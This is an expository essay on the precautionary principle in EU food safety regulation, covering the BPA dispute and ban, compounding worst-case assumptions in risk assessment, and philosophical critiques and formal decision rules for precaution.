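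Article 30 of the EU's general food law, Regulation 178/2002, requires EFSA and a body that disagrees with it on a substantial scientific point to work together, either to resolve the disagreement or to publish a joint document that explains the contested issues and identifies the uncertainties in the data. EFSA published one with EMA and another with BfR on 19 April 2023, together with the new TDI.

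EFSA and EMA had discussed the draft in February 2022 and met again on 29 November, a week before EFSA's panel adopted its final opinion. They concluded that they could not agree on a TDI because their methods, purposes and definitions of harm differed. EMA mostly assesses medicines using studies that companies carry out under official test guidelines. EFSA had to evaluate everything that academics and companies had published about a chemical already in use. If EMA had adopted EFSA's approach for BPA, it would have departed from methods that medicines regulators use worldwide.

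The joint documents are useful because they show outsiders exactly where the agencies disagree, whereas a reader who knew only the two limits might assume that one agency had miscalculated. But Article 30 gives neither agency's view priority, and it does not provide for an arbiter or a new experiment.

Leist and colleagues proposed that agencies should be able to commission a study when existing ones contradict each other. They suggested repeating the mouse experiment with higher doses as well, to see whether Th17 cells increase further and whether the animals develop inflammation. This experiment could answer the first objection fairly directly, but it would not settle how far the results apply to people or how much proof a regulator should require before acting.

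### The Commission's ban

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024) banned BPA in food packaging, kitchenware and other materials that touch food. The European Commission relied on EFSA's opinion and did not mention the objections of EMA or BfR in its stated reasons. Article 30 required the agencies to publish their disagreement but did not require the Commission to respond to it.

The choice of TDI affected the kind of measure as well as its strictness. The Commission explained that it could not simply lower the limit on how much BPA may pass from packaging into food, because no test can reliably measure the tiny amounts that the new TDI would allow. Suppose an adult weighing 60 kg eats 1 kg of packaged food a day and takes in BPA from no other source. With EFSA's TDI, the food could contain at most 12 ng of BPA per kilogram, but the regulation generally requires tests that can detect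 1,000 ng. With BfR's TDI, the limit would be 12,000 ng, about a quarter of the old limit of 50,000 ng. That amount is easy to detect, so a stricter limit would have been a practical alternative to a ban.

The Commission might still have had other reasons to ban BPA. The EU had classified it as toxic to reproduction in 2016 and later identified it as a hormone disruptor. These classifications describe hazards but do not establish how much BPA in food is too much.

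The Commission exempted certain filtration membranes, and coatings on containers that hold more than 1,000 litres, provided that no detectable BPA passes into the food. The membranes remove germs and other contaminants from food, and no workable substitute was available. The ban took effect on 20 January 2025, with transition periods for most products.

In February 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/250* (2026) corrected mistakes in the rules and clarified the deadlines without reopening the scientific question. Since 20 July 2026 manufacturers have not been allowed to put most new single-use packaging made with BPA on the market. They have until 20 January 2028 for cans and jars of preserved fruit, vegetables and fish, and for packaging with BPA only in its outer coating. Companies have 12 months after each deadline to fill packaging that was already on the market,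 and shops may sell the food until stocks run out. Reusable items such as bottles and storage boxes may stay on sale until 20 July 2027 if manufacturers first supplied them before the 2026 deadline.

### Credible minority opinions

Under the Commission's 2000 Communication, decision-makers in disputes like this one should take due account of advice even if only a minority of scientists supports it, provided that those scientists have a recognised credibility and reputation. This rule is sensible because often only a few people notice a danger at first, but it is much harder to apply than it looks.

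It is unclear who was in the minority in the BPA dispute. Besides EMA and BfR, the US Food and Drug Administration and expert bodies in the Netherlands and Britain had raised many of the same points about EFSA's draft. EFSA may have been in the minority by number of agencies, but EU law appoints it to give advice on food, and some academic researchers supported it. The test of credibility does not help either, since all these agencies have a recognised reputation.

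In 2011 France's food and health safety agency, ANSES, reported "proven effects" of BPA in animals and "suspected effects" in people, while EFSA still considered 50,000 ng/kg a day safe. In their joint report under Article 30 (EFSA, 2011), the agencies attributed part of the difference to being at different stages of the assessment. ANSES was only identifying hazards, so it also counted studies in which researchers injected BPA under the skin. EFSA was setting a limit for food and used only studies that tested several oral doses. It also found serious flaws in many of the studies behind ANSES's concerns.

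EFSA's limit is now 250,000 times lower than the one it defended in 2011. A regulator who had dismissed the French warning as a minority view would therefore have been relying on a consensus that did not last. The change does not prove that ANSES was right at the time, because the new limit depends on a mouse experiment that nobody had yet done. France acted alone, and in 2023 it was still the only country with a complete ban, according to AFP's *EU watchdogs disagree about health risk of Bisphenol A* (2023).

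Reputation can also be a poor guide to the quality of evidence. According to FoodNavigator's *Industry and independent studies on BPA “deviate strongly”, say experts* (2013), Andreas Gies of Germany's federal environment agency and the biologist Ana Soto argued that industry-funded studies found effects of BPA only at far higher doses than studies from other laboratories did. Such a pattern gives regulators reason to check how the studies were designed, but funding alone does not show which results are correct.

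The Communication does not say how much weight a minority opinion should have. If a single credible warning were always decisive, the most worried agency would in effect set the limit for everyone. The rule appears in a passage about not using a lack of proof as an excuse for inaction, so it was probably written with warnings in mind. But its wording applies equally to a credible minority that considers a substance safe, and a minister facing both kinds of minority would have to take due account of each.

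## Worst-case assumptions and how they multiply

When data are missing or experts cannot agree, assessors can use a worst-case assumption, which is a deliberately pessimistic value. For example, if they don't know how many foods will contain the sweetener, they can assume that every sweetened food will. The European Commission acknowledged that combining several such assumptions exaggerates the real risk, but added that this "gives a certain assurance that it will not be underestimated". It did not say how large the exaggeration might be.

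### The arithmetic

Suppose the estimated risk is the product of three uncertain numbers: the sweetener's concentration in food, the amount people eat and its toxicity. Assessors often describe such numbers with a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the number follows a bell curve. The number is as likely to be above its median as below it, but it can occasionally be far above. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the 95th percentile, which the true number has only a 5% chance of exceeding, is

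e^1.645 = 5.18 times the median

A cautious assessor who uses this value for all three numbers gets a risk of

5.18 × 5.18 × 5.18 = 139 times the median

But if the three numbers are independent, they are unlikely to be so high all at once. The standard deviation of the product's logarithm is √3, or about 1.73, and not 3. The true 95th percentile of the risk is therefore only

e^(1.645 × 1.73) = 17 times the median

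The assessor's estimate is about 8 times higher than that. It lies near the 99.8th percentile of the risk, so she accepted a 5% chance of being too low at each step and ended up with a chance of about 0.2%. The effect grows quickly with the number of inputs:

| Inputs set at their 95th percentile | Chance that the true risk is higher | Estimate compared with the true 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
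| 1 | 1 in 20 | the same |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 1 in 460 | 8 times |
| 4 | 1 in 2,000 | 27 times |
| 5 | 1 in 8,500 | 94 times |

These figures apply to independent inputs that are all equally uncertain. If one input is much more uncertain than the others, the exaggeration is smaller. It disappears if the inputs always rise and fall together, because all three would then reach their 95th percentiles at the same time.

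Critics of cautious assessments have sometimes overstated the problem. *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (Finkel, 1989) describes a popular shortcut in which critics multiply together the 5% chance that each input is too low. For three inputs, this gives a 1 in 8,000 chance that the final estimate is too low, instead of 1 in 460. The shortcut counts only cases in which all three values are too low, but the risk can also exceed the estimate when one value is far too low and the other two are too high.

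Finkel also pointed out that an unlikely estimate can still be reasonable. If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the average risk is higher than the overall 95th percentile, because a small chance of an enormous risk raises the average so much. A regulator who wants to know how many illnesses to expect needs the average, so even the 95th percentile would be too low. The uncertainty in the sweetener example is smaller, and the average is only 4.5 times the median, so an estimate of 139 times the median is far too high for this purpose.

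### Melamine in chocolate

Assessors can avoid much of this exaggeration by combining the uncertainties by calculation. Benford and colleagues compared several ways of doing so, using a 2008 case in which milk powder from China contained melamine. Melamine is rich in nitrogen, so it can make milk appear higher in protein, but it can also damage the kidneys. EFSA had to assess the risk to Europeans who ate chocolate and biscuits made with the powder. Benford and colleagues chose many of their inputs only to illustrate the methods, so their results are not a serious estimate of the danger.

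For chocolate, the calculation is

exposure = melamine in milk powder × share of milk powder in chocolate × chocolate eaten / body weight

The simplest method is interval analysis, in which assessors give each input a lowest and a highest value. Here they wanted the exposure of the worst-off one-year-old, but they were unsure which worst-case values were right:

| Input | Milder worst case | Harsher worst case |
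|---|---|---|
| Melamine in milk powder | 2,563 mg/kg | 6,100 mg/kg |
| Milk powder in chocolate | 28% | 30% |
| Chocolate eaten in a day | 50 g | 100 g |
| Child's body weight | 6.5 kg | 5.5 kg |
| Exposure per kg of body weight | 5.5 mg | 33.3 mg |

The higher result is 67 times the TDI of 0.5 mg/kg, but it requires extreme assumptions. The lower of the two melamine figures was already the highest anyone had measured. The higher one is the amount needed to fake all the protein in milk powder, and a powder with that much melamine would contain no milk. Interval analysis doesn't show how unlikely this is.

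Probability bounds analysis, the method behind the earlier calculation for the child who eats the sweetener, can also put an upper limit on the chance that the true exposure is higher than an estimate. In the melamine example, there was at most a 3.5% chance that the worst powder contained more than 3,750 mg/kg of melamine, and at most a 2% to 2.5% chance that each of the other three inputs was worse than a chosen value. Together, these four values give an exposure of 18.8 mg/kg. Adding the four probabilities gives at most a 10% chance that the true exposure is higher. The drawback is that the real chance may be much smaller than 10%.

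Monte Carlo simulation gives the fullest answer. A computer draws a random value for each input from a probability distribution, calculates the exposure and repeats this many times. The median result for the worst-off child was 10.6 mg/kg, and only 2.5% of the results were above 14.8 mg/kg, which is less than half the maximum from interval analysis. But experts have to supply a complete distribution for every input and specify how the inputs are related. If heavier children eat more chocolate but the computer draws weight and consumption independently, it will simulate too many light children who eat a lot of chocolate.

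All three figures describe a child with extreme exposure. Benford and colleagues ran a second simulation of how exposure varied among one-year-olds who ate contaminated Chinese chocolate. On a typical day, a child took in 0.0045 mg/kg, less than 1% of the TDI. The children exceeded the TDI on an estimated 2.7% of days (uncertainty range 0.4% to 5.5%). A minister who hears only that a child could take in 67 times the safe amount will probably think typical exposure is much higher than it is.

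### How much caution is enough

EFSA's scientists still accepted the use of cautious values, which are quick, simple and often good enough. If even the worst-case exposure is below the TDI, assessors don't need a simulation. But the scientists advised assessors to work out how much of the uncertainty these values cover, and to consider probability bounds analysis more often because it takes little work.

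Benford and colleagues distinguished two meanings of "conservative". It can mean that an estimate has a high probability of being on the safe side, which they called coverage, or that it is far above what the risk could turn out to be. Decision-makers need to know both, because low coverage may leave people unprotected and an estimate that is far too high may lead to needlessly strict rules. Scientists who call an estimate conservative without giving a probability in effect decide how much risk is acceptable. Benford and colleagues wanted decision-makers to make that decision by choosing the level of coverage, and scientists to find the estimate that provides it.

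For standard procedures, scientists can do this once and then apply the result to many products. When EFSA revised its method for assessing the risk of pesticides to birds, it compared the method's predictions of acute risk with bird deaths in field experiments. It had no such data for mammals or for effects on reproduction, and relied on expert judgement for those.

Better data can also unintentionally reduce the coverage. A default safety factor is large enough for most chemicals, but a factor based on measurements of one chemical is usually an average. There may be about a 50% chance that the true value is higher, although good measurements make it unlikely to be much higher. Assessors who replace one of the sweetener's default factors with a measured one therefore need to check whether the whole calculation is still cautious enough.

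### Counting the same doubt twice

The European Commission wanted the rules for scientific caution, such as the use of safety factors, settled before an assessment begins, whereas political decision-makers apply the precautionary principle after the assessment.

A minister can easily allow for a doubt that the scientists have already allowed for. Suppose the rats ate the sweetener for only a few months, so the toxicologists halved the TDI from 0.5 to 0.25 mg/kg. The minister reads in their report that there are no long-term studies. To be safe, she sets limits for food that keep everyone's intake below half the new TDI. The rules are now four times stricter because of the short study, although the toxicologists thought a factor of 2 was enough.

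Finkel had no doubt that regulators occasionally mistook an upper limit for a best estimate and added a further margin. He considered this a problem of education rather than a fault in the estimates. But education will not help much if the minister cannot tell what the number already allows for. In its guidelines, the Commission addresses this by asking scientists to describe the assumptions they used to make up for missing data.

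A second layer of caution is not always double counting. The minister might restrict the sweetener further because nobody has studied its effect on gut bacteria, a doubt the TDI does not allow for. She might also decide that the scientists' usual level of coverage is too low for a product that small children eat every day, which is a value judgement for her to make as minister.

### Uneven pessimism and the wrong priorities

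Cautious estimates exaggerate some risks more than others, so they can mislead a regulator deciding which risk to tackle first. This would not happen if every estimate were too high by the same factor. Finkel, who defended cautious assessment against most of its critics, accepted this objection. He credited it to Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser, who called the problem "asymmetric conservatism" in 1986.

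His example was the assumption that somebody lives at the edge of every hazardous waste site, where the pollution leaves it. Suppose a regulator uses this assumption to estimate that site A will cause 4 cancers per 10,000 residents and site B will cause 8. A family does live at the edge of site A, and the true figure there is 3. The nearest house to site B is hundreds of metres away, and the true figure there is 1. If both sites have the same number of residents and the regulator can afford to clean up only one, she would choose site B and prevent a third as many cancers as she would have by choosing site A.

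Pessimistic rules can also discourage research. If a regulator always uses the animal study that makes a chemical look most dangerous, a company has almost no reason to pay for another study, because a reassuring result would change nothing.

Many of these arguments concerned Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. GAO's *Superfund* (1995), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress, explained that risk assessments could determine the cost of a clean-up but often relied on assumptions because data were limited. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argued that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was overshooting its own target. The agency had decided that the remaining cancer risk should be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and that no more than 5–10% of the exposed population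 should face a higher risk than the goal. But its technical guidance required assessors to combine so many cautious values that clean-ups had to achieve far more than this. An assessor who multiplied three independent, equally variable inputs at their 95th percentiles would leave only about 0.2% of people above the goal, a level of protection that people may want but that the EPA had not openly chosen.

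### What the assessments leave out

The main reply to the critics is that risk assessments also leave out things that would make the risk higher. Finkel gave several examples from American cancer assessments of the 1980s:

- **Mixtures.** Assessors usually added up the risks of different substances. But asbestos workers who had smoked had a cancer rate more than three times what adding the two excess risks would predict.
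- **Sensitive people.** Assessors applied one estimate of a substance's potency to everyone. A preliminary study by Finkel suggested that 5% of people might be about 25 times more susceptible to cancer than the average person, and 1% about 100 times.
- **Overlooked exposure.** People can take in more of some pollutants by breathing the vapour from a hot shower than by drinking the same water.
- **Effects at low doses.** Vinyl chloride, which manufacturers use to make PVC, looked nine times less potent when scientists extrapolated from high doses than when they used low ones. The body converts it into a carcinogen with enzymes that cannot keep up at high doses.

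More detailed science does not always remove the problem. In 1987 the EPA reduced its estimate of the potency of methylene chloride, a solvent, by a factor of 8.8. It used a new model with 46 biological quantities, such as blood flow and organ weight, and a single best estimate for each. Two government scientists then repeated the calculation with a plausible range for every quantity and found a greater than 5% chance that the EPA should have raised its estimate instead.

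These examples are good reasons not to remove pessimistic assumptions one at a time and call the result realistic, but they do much less to answer Nichols and Zeckhauser. An exaggerated estimate of how much water people drink may happen to offset the omission of vapour from their showers for some pollutants but not others, and the regulator will not know which. Finkel himself found it unsatisfying to reach a correct answer through flawed calculations. He also warned that replacing worst cases with best estimates would not necessarily correct the ranking of risks. It would be better to include the missing effects directly where scientists have data on them. EU assessors already do this in part for substances with a TDI, through the factor of 10 for differences among people.

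### When nobody can name the worst case

To calculate a worst case, assessors need some limit on how bad the harm can get. Melamine had one, because a fraudster has no reason to add more than it takes to fake all the protein. A new infectious agent has no comparable limit, because it can multiply and spread, and even a very small release could eventually expose almost any number of people. Safety factors do not help either when scientists only suspect a cause and have no dose to divide. The European Commission intended the precautionary principle for this kind of case.

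Assessors could still pick a limit, but their choice would determine the result. If they made it a hundred times higher, the worst case could become a hundred times worse without any new evidence. Benford and colleagues wanted assessors to consider calling the assessment inconclusive instead of giving a result that depends on such an assumption. EFSA gave such a result in 2008, when it warned that children who ate large amounts of both contaminated biscuits and chocolate could exceed the TDI for melamine more than threefold. It added that it did not know whether anyone in Europe was exposed to that much.

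Such problems are most likely with new or complex technologies, including AI models, whose testers cannot list everything users might try. A minister who wants the option with the least bad worst outcome would first have to know how badly each option could turn out.

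## The objection that precaution forbids every option

A minister who compares worst outcomes has to include the worst outcomes of her own rules. A ban can also hurt people, for instance by keeping a useful medicine from patients. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein based the best-known objection to the precautionary principle on this point. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he argued that the strong form of the principle gives regulators no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing.

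### Sunstein's argument

As Sunstein defined it, the strong form requires regulators to act against any possible risk to people or nature, however thin the evidence and however expensive the rules. The risk needs only a minimum of scientific plausibility. His argument then has four steps:

1. Regulators must not do anything that may cause serious harm, even if nobody has proved the harm.
2. Allowing a new product may cause serious harm.
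3. Banning or restricting it may also cause serious harm.
4. Regulators must therefore neither allow the product nor ban or restrict it.

Suppose a disease kills 200 of every 10,000 patients a year. Trials show that a new drug halves deaths, but an animal study suggests that it may cause fatal liver failure in a few people. If the regulator approves the drug, some patients may die of liver failure. If she refuses it, the disease will kill 100 more of every 10,000 patients each year than it would have with the drug. If she asks for three more years of trials, the delay will lead to about 300 extra deaths per 10,000 patients. A regulator who must avoid every plausible risk to life cannot choose any of these options.

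Sunstein pointed to a similar problem with antidepressants. One study linked heavy use of some antidepressants to breast cancer and another found no overall association, but going untreated also has psychological and physical risks.

Regulation can also push people towards something more dangerous. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. When the US government considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the cost could force water companies to close, leaving people to dig wells with even more arsenic.

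Finally, expensive rules may harm health by making people poorer. Sunstein cited estimates that one person dies for every $7.25 million or $15 million that regulation costs. At those rates, the arsenic limit, which would have cost over $200 million a year, would have caused about 13 to 28 deaths a year. It might have saved as few as 5 lives a year or more than 100. Researchers dispute the link between regulatory costs and deaths, and Sunstein did not endorse either figure. A plausible link was enough for his argument, because the strong form of the principle requires no stronger evidence of harm.

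He explained the principle's popularity partly by psychology. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so deaths from a new drug upset them more than deaths the drug could have prevented. They also tend to think of nature as harmless and to focus on one danger at a time.

Sunstein did not object to the weak form of the principle. He called the European Commission's guidelines "generally quite sensible" because they call for proportionate measures and for examining costs and benefits. He objected to banning a product until its maker has proved it safe, regardless of what patients or consumers lose in the meantime.

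Defenders of the principle have accused Sunstein of attacking a straw man. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, they reply that most versions require a severe danger, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Both points are true, but the objection still applies to the strong form, because a regulator has to compare the risks to find out which is greater, and the strong form does not require that comparison. Sunstein accepted that an amended principle could avoid paralysis, but thought it would then be much like ordinary weighing of benefits and costs.

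Another reply is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, so deaths from an approved drug count for more than deaths from the disease it treats. The philosopher Daniel Steel defends the precautionary principle but rejects this reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. A government that restricts a product is also acting, so it causes the harm that results from the restriction.

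### Peterson's proof

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, went further than Sunstein and argued that no version of the principle works as a rule for choosing between options that may end in disaster. Martin Peterson, a philosopher, proved two theorems to support this. The more general one shows that nobody can satisfy all of these conditions at once:

- Precaution: if one option is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, prefer the other. This applies only if the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
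- Dominance: if one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
- Total order: the decision-maker can rank all the options, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- The Archimedean condition: if a good outcome becomes less likely and a less good but tolerable one more likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome makes up for this exactly.

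"Fatal" here means bad enough to trigger the principle, whether or not anyone dies. Peterson used only comparisons such as "more likely", but the conflict is easier to see with numbers:

| | Cure | Partial relief | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| Drug B | 40% | 59% | 1% |

Drug B cures fewer patients than drug A but also kills fewer. Under the Archimedean condition, some reduction in the risk of death exactly makes up for the lost cures. If that reduction is from 2% with drug A to 1% with drug B, the two drugs are equally good. But death is twice as likely with drug A, so the precaution condition implies that drug B is better, which contradicts the conclusion that they are equally good.

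Peterson's other theorem replaces the Archimedean condition with covariance, the condition that an option is better if a bad outcome is less likely, other things being equal. It also uses a cruder version of precaution, in which two options with the same chance of a fatal outcome are equally good. Suppose two factories each have a 3% chance of a fatal accident, which would probably kill ten people at the first and a thousand at the second. The factories are equally good under the crude version, but the first is better under covariance. This theorem is less damaging because a defender of precaution can drop the claim that all fatal outcomes count the same.

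Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, challenged the premises of the more general theorem. The proof requires a list of possible outcomes, but many people want the principle most when nobody can list them all. He also objected that the Archimedean condition assumes that ordinary benefits can make up for a risk of catastrophe, which a believer in precaution denies.

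The second objection is now much weaker. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proved a similar conflict without assuming dominance or a total order, and with a much weaker Archimedean condition. This condition requires only that, in at least one choice, an option with a clearly higher chance of catastrophe is still acceptable. The two options need not be equally good, or even comparable in value. The proof still needs a list of outcomes, but the list can be rough and provisional.

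A defender can avoid the contradiction by never accepting a higher chance of catastrophe for any benefit, but Stefánsson (2019), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, noted that most defenders accept some trade-offs to avoid the charge of absolutism. Those who do must give up precaution as an automatic rule of choice. Peterson's result does not affect the cautious assumptions toxicologists make in risk assessment, and he accepted that the principle could still guide what decision-makers believe.

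### Manson's three parts

Neil Manson, a philosopher who criticised the principle in 2002, showed where a defender could change it. He found three parts in every version, as Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. The harm condition describes the damage that an activity might do. The knowledge condition sets how much evidence is needed that the activity would cause that damage. The remedy is the response, which can range from a ban to more research.

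Manson's main target was what he called the catastrophe principle, a version of the precautionary principle that requires precaution whenever a catastrophe is possible, however unlikely. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. Critics of the wager reply that God might instead punish people who believe only to be on the safe side. Similarly, any precaution might itself lead to a catastrophe.

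A regulator can avoid forbidding every option by changing how much evidence the principle requires and what response it calls for. For the new drug, she might require stronger evidence than one animal study before refusing approval, and order regular blood tests in the meantime. The principle then no longer applies to every conceivable danger, and it allows responses other than a ban.

But Manson doesn't say how much evidence she should require. If she requires too little, every option counts as dangerous again, and if she requires too much, the principle no longer covers the uncertain risks it was meant for. Turner and Hartzell also saw a problem with choosing the remedy. If nobody understands how the drug damages the liver, nobody can be sure that blood tests will reveal the damage in time.

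A higher threshold of evidence does not always prevent a contradiction either because, as Steel pointed out, the harm from the precaution may meet the same threshold. Trials have already shown that patients die without the drug, so those deaths would meet almost any standard of evidence.

### Gardiner's conditions and maximin

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed limiting the principle to cases where it makes sense to consider only the worst outcomes. In those cases he applied a rule called maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is best. Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between an option worth either 7 or 6 and one worth either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, even if the second is almost certain to yield 15.

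Gardiner therefore adapted conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. Regulators should use maximin only if:

- they have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes they consider are realistic.

A new sweetener comes closer to meeting these conditions than a life-saving drug does. Suppose a regulator can allow unrestricted sale, allow limited sale in a few products, or ban the sweetener. She values the possible results in arbitrary units, with a ban at zero:

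| | If harmless | If harmful | Worst outcome | Expected value at 1% chance of harm | Expected value at 10% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted sale | 10 | −500 | −500 | 4.9 | −41 |
| Limited sale | 4 | −20 | −20 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For unrestricted sale with a 1% chance of harm, it is

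0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−500) = 4.9

If the chance of harm is 1%, unrestricted sale has the highest expected value. Limited sale is best between about 1.2% and 17%, and a ban is best above that. A regulator who knows only that the chance is between 1% and 10% cannot tell from expected value whether to restrict sales. Maximin selects the ban whatever the probability, because the ban's worst outcome, zero, is better than the worst outcome of either alternative.

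Gardiner's rule would not necessarily lead to a ban. If a loss of 500 is intolerable but a loss of 20 is not, the rule's conditions support rejecting unrestricted sale. Limited sale has no intolerable outcome, so the conditions do not support choosing a ban over it.

This reply defends the principle in cases where a cheap measure is sure to prevent a disaster. Gardiner compared this to buying insurance. The reply also helps opposing sides identify what they disagree about. Gardiner thought disputes over climate policy were more about whether the conditions hold, such as which outcomes are unacceptable, than about the rule itself.

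Gardiner's conditions also mean that the rule covers few difficult cases. It does not apply to the drug, because patients care a great deal about being cured and neither approval nor refusal guarantees an acceptable outcome. Steel objected that where the conditions hold, the choice is so easy that many other rules lead to the same answer. He concluded that Gardiner had avoided contradiction only at the risk of saying something trivial. This is a little harsh, since governments have often delayed even cheap precautions, but Steel is right that the rule offers little help with the hard trade-offs regulators usually face.

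Sunstein also objected that maximin directs money towards the least understood risks, because their worst cases look worst. He added that it can lead regulators to react to a worst case when they would do better to gather information.

People have also proposed rules other than maximin as formal versions of precaution. One is minimax regret, which selects the option with the smallest possible shortfall from the best available result, judged by its worst case. Someone who says "be cautious" could mean either rule, and the two can select different options. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described a dying lake that iron acetate might save. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water (−5), but the death of the lake would be worse (−12). Maximin selects doing nothing, because the lake could die despite the treatment, for a total of −17. Minimax regret selects treatment, because doing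 nothing would fall short by 7 if treatment would have worked, while treatment would fall short by only 5 if it failed.

A regulator can also give worst cases more weight without ignoring everything else, as *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (Buchak, 2023) proposed. Stewart discussed a two-step rule that combines trade-offs with caution. The regulator first keeps only the options that have the highest expected value for at least one probability she considers possible. In the sweetener example, with a range of 1% to 10%, this removes the ban. She then chooses the remaining option with the highest minimum expected value, which is limited sale, at 1.6 compared with −41 for unrestricted sale. The result is sensible, but the rule applies caution only to options that have already passed a test of expected value, and somebody has to choose the range of probabilities.

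### Steel's tests: consistency and efficiency

Steel kept Manson's adjustable parts but added tests for choosing among the possible versions of the principle. He starts from the premise that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. His consistency test then requires that the version of the principle used to justify a measure not also give grounds for rejecting it. Among the measures that pass, his efficiency test requires choosing the least costly.

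Suppose the regulator starts with the version "If there is some scientific evidence that a decision will cause deaths, do not take it." This version forbids approving the drug because of the animal study and forbids refusing it because of the trials, so it fails the consistency test. Steel's procedure is to choose a safety target and then the least demanding standard of evidence that gives consistent results. If the regulator requires evidence from human trials, the rule forbids only refusal, and the regulator can approve the drug.

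She may still be able to take precautions against liver failure. If monthly blood tests harm nobody and do not keep patients from the drug, she can recommend them without contradicting herself, even under a low standard of evidence. If they protect patients as well as a hospital stay would, they are the more efficient precaution because they cost less.

Steel's tests meet Sunstein's objection because they require a regulator to judge the precaution by the same standard as the danger. They also exclude some bad arguments. Steel wrote that the precautionary principle cannot justify a pre-emptive war, such as the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, if no version of the principle can consistently recommend it.

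But the tests make the answer depend on which harm has better evidence. The benefits of a drug usually show up in trials before its rare side effects do, so a higher standard of evidence can favour approval even if the side effects later turn out to outweigh the benefits. The same standard may favour banning an industrial chemical if the costs of a ban are more speculative than the harm. The tests are also less simple than the strong form, because the regulator has to choose the safety target herself. Two regulators with different targets may reach different decisions from the same evidence.

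### When every option has a conceivable catastrophe

These replies are all weaker if someone can describe a disaster for every option. Suppose a critic claims that the sweetener would prevent an epidemic of diabetes, so that banning it could cause a loss of 600 and limiting its sale a loss of 300. The worst outcomes are now −500 for unrestricted sale, −300 for limited sale and −600 for a ban. Maximin now selects limited sale, and the ban has gone from the best option to the worst without any new evidence.

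Defenders therefore want to exclude fanciful disasters. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster lists several names for this requirement, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement" and Gardiner's "realistic outcomes". The requirement works well when only one side can point to a plausible mechanism. Without evidence that the sweetener would prevent an epidemic, the regulator can ignore the critic's figures.

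The objection still applies when the disasters on both sides are plausible. A country that builds nuclear power stations risks a serious accident, and one that burns coal instead contributes to climate change. Gardiner's rule does not apply if neither option guarantees an acceptable minimum. Under Steel's consistency test, any standard that both dangers meet counts against both options. The country could consider alternatives such as solar power, but Sunstein noted that these can be expensive or hard to build on the necessary scale. Stewart mentions a similar question about slowing AI research, which might help prevent human extinction or might delay large improvements in millions of lives.

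In such cases regulators have to estimate how likely and how severe each disaster is, even if only roughly. More research may improve the estimates, but people remain exposed to one danger or the other while it goes on. For the drug, waiting three more years for trials would result in about 300 additional deaths among every 10,000 patients, so the regulator has to compare those deaths with the ones that better evidence might prevent.

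## Weighing wrongful restriction against wrongful approval

A regulator deciding on a new product can make two kinds of mistake. Wrongful restriction keeps a harmless product from people who would have benefited from it, and wrongful approval exposes people to a harmful one. Unless the science improves, a regulator who makes fewer mistakes of one kind makes more of the other. Economists have built models in which the amount of precaution depends on how likely and how harmful each mistake is.

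### How much evidence is enough

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, used signal detection theory, a statistical method for deciding whether a noisy measurement contains a real signal. Suppose studies give every product a score, and a higher score is stronger evidence of harm. The scores of harmless products follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of harmful products follow one centred on d'. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so d' measures how well the scores separate harmful products from harmless ones. A randomly chosen harmless product scores higher than a randomly chosen harmful one about 24% of the time when d' = 1, and about 2% of the time when d' = 3.

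To keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible, the regulator should restrict a product if

score > d'/2 + ln(B)/d'

where

B = (chance of no harm / chance of harm) × (cost of wrongful restriction / cost of wrongful approval)

If B is 1, the threshold is halfway between the two curves. If B is smaller, because harm is likely or wrongful approval would do a lot of damage, the threshold is lower, so weaker evidence is enough to justify restriction.

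Suppose 5% of new sweeteners are harmful and wrongful approval is 100 times as bad as wrongful restriction. Then B = (0.95/0.05) × (1/100) = 0.19, and ln(B) is −1.66. With d' = 1, the threshold is 0.5 − 1.66 = −1.16, so the regulator restricts even a sweetener that looks as safe as the average harmless one. The table shows the results for 1,000 sweeteners, 50 of them harmful, with better and worse science. In its last column, each wrongful restriction counts as 1 and each wrongful approval as 100.

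| d' | Threshold | Harmless products restricted | Harmful products restricted | Total cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3.07 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 950 |
| 1 | −1.16 | 88% | 98% | 910 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 43% | 97% | 579 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 17% | 98% | 263 |

The regulator stops nearly all the harmful products in every row, so better science mainly helps the makers and users of harmless ones. Approving all 1,000 sweeteners would result in a loss of 5,000, and restricting all of them would result in a loss of 950. With d' = 1, using the studies reduces the loss by only about 4% compared with a blanket ban.

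The result also depends heavily on how much worse wrongful approval is than wrongful restriction. If it is only 10 times as bad, B rises to 1.9. With d' = 1, the regulator then restricts 13% of the harmless products but only 44% of the harmful ones.

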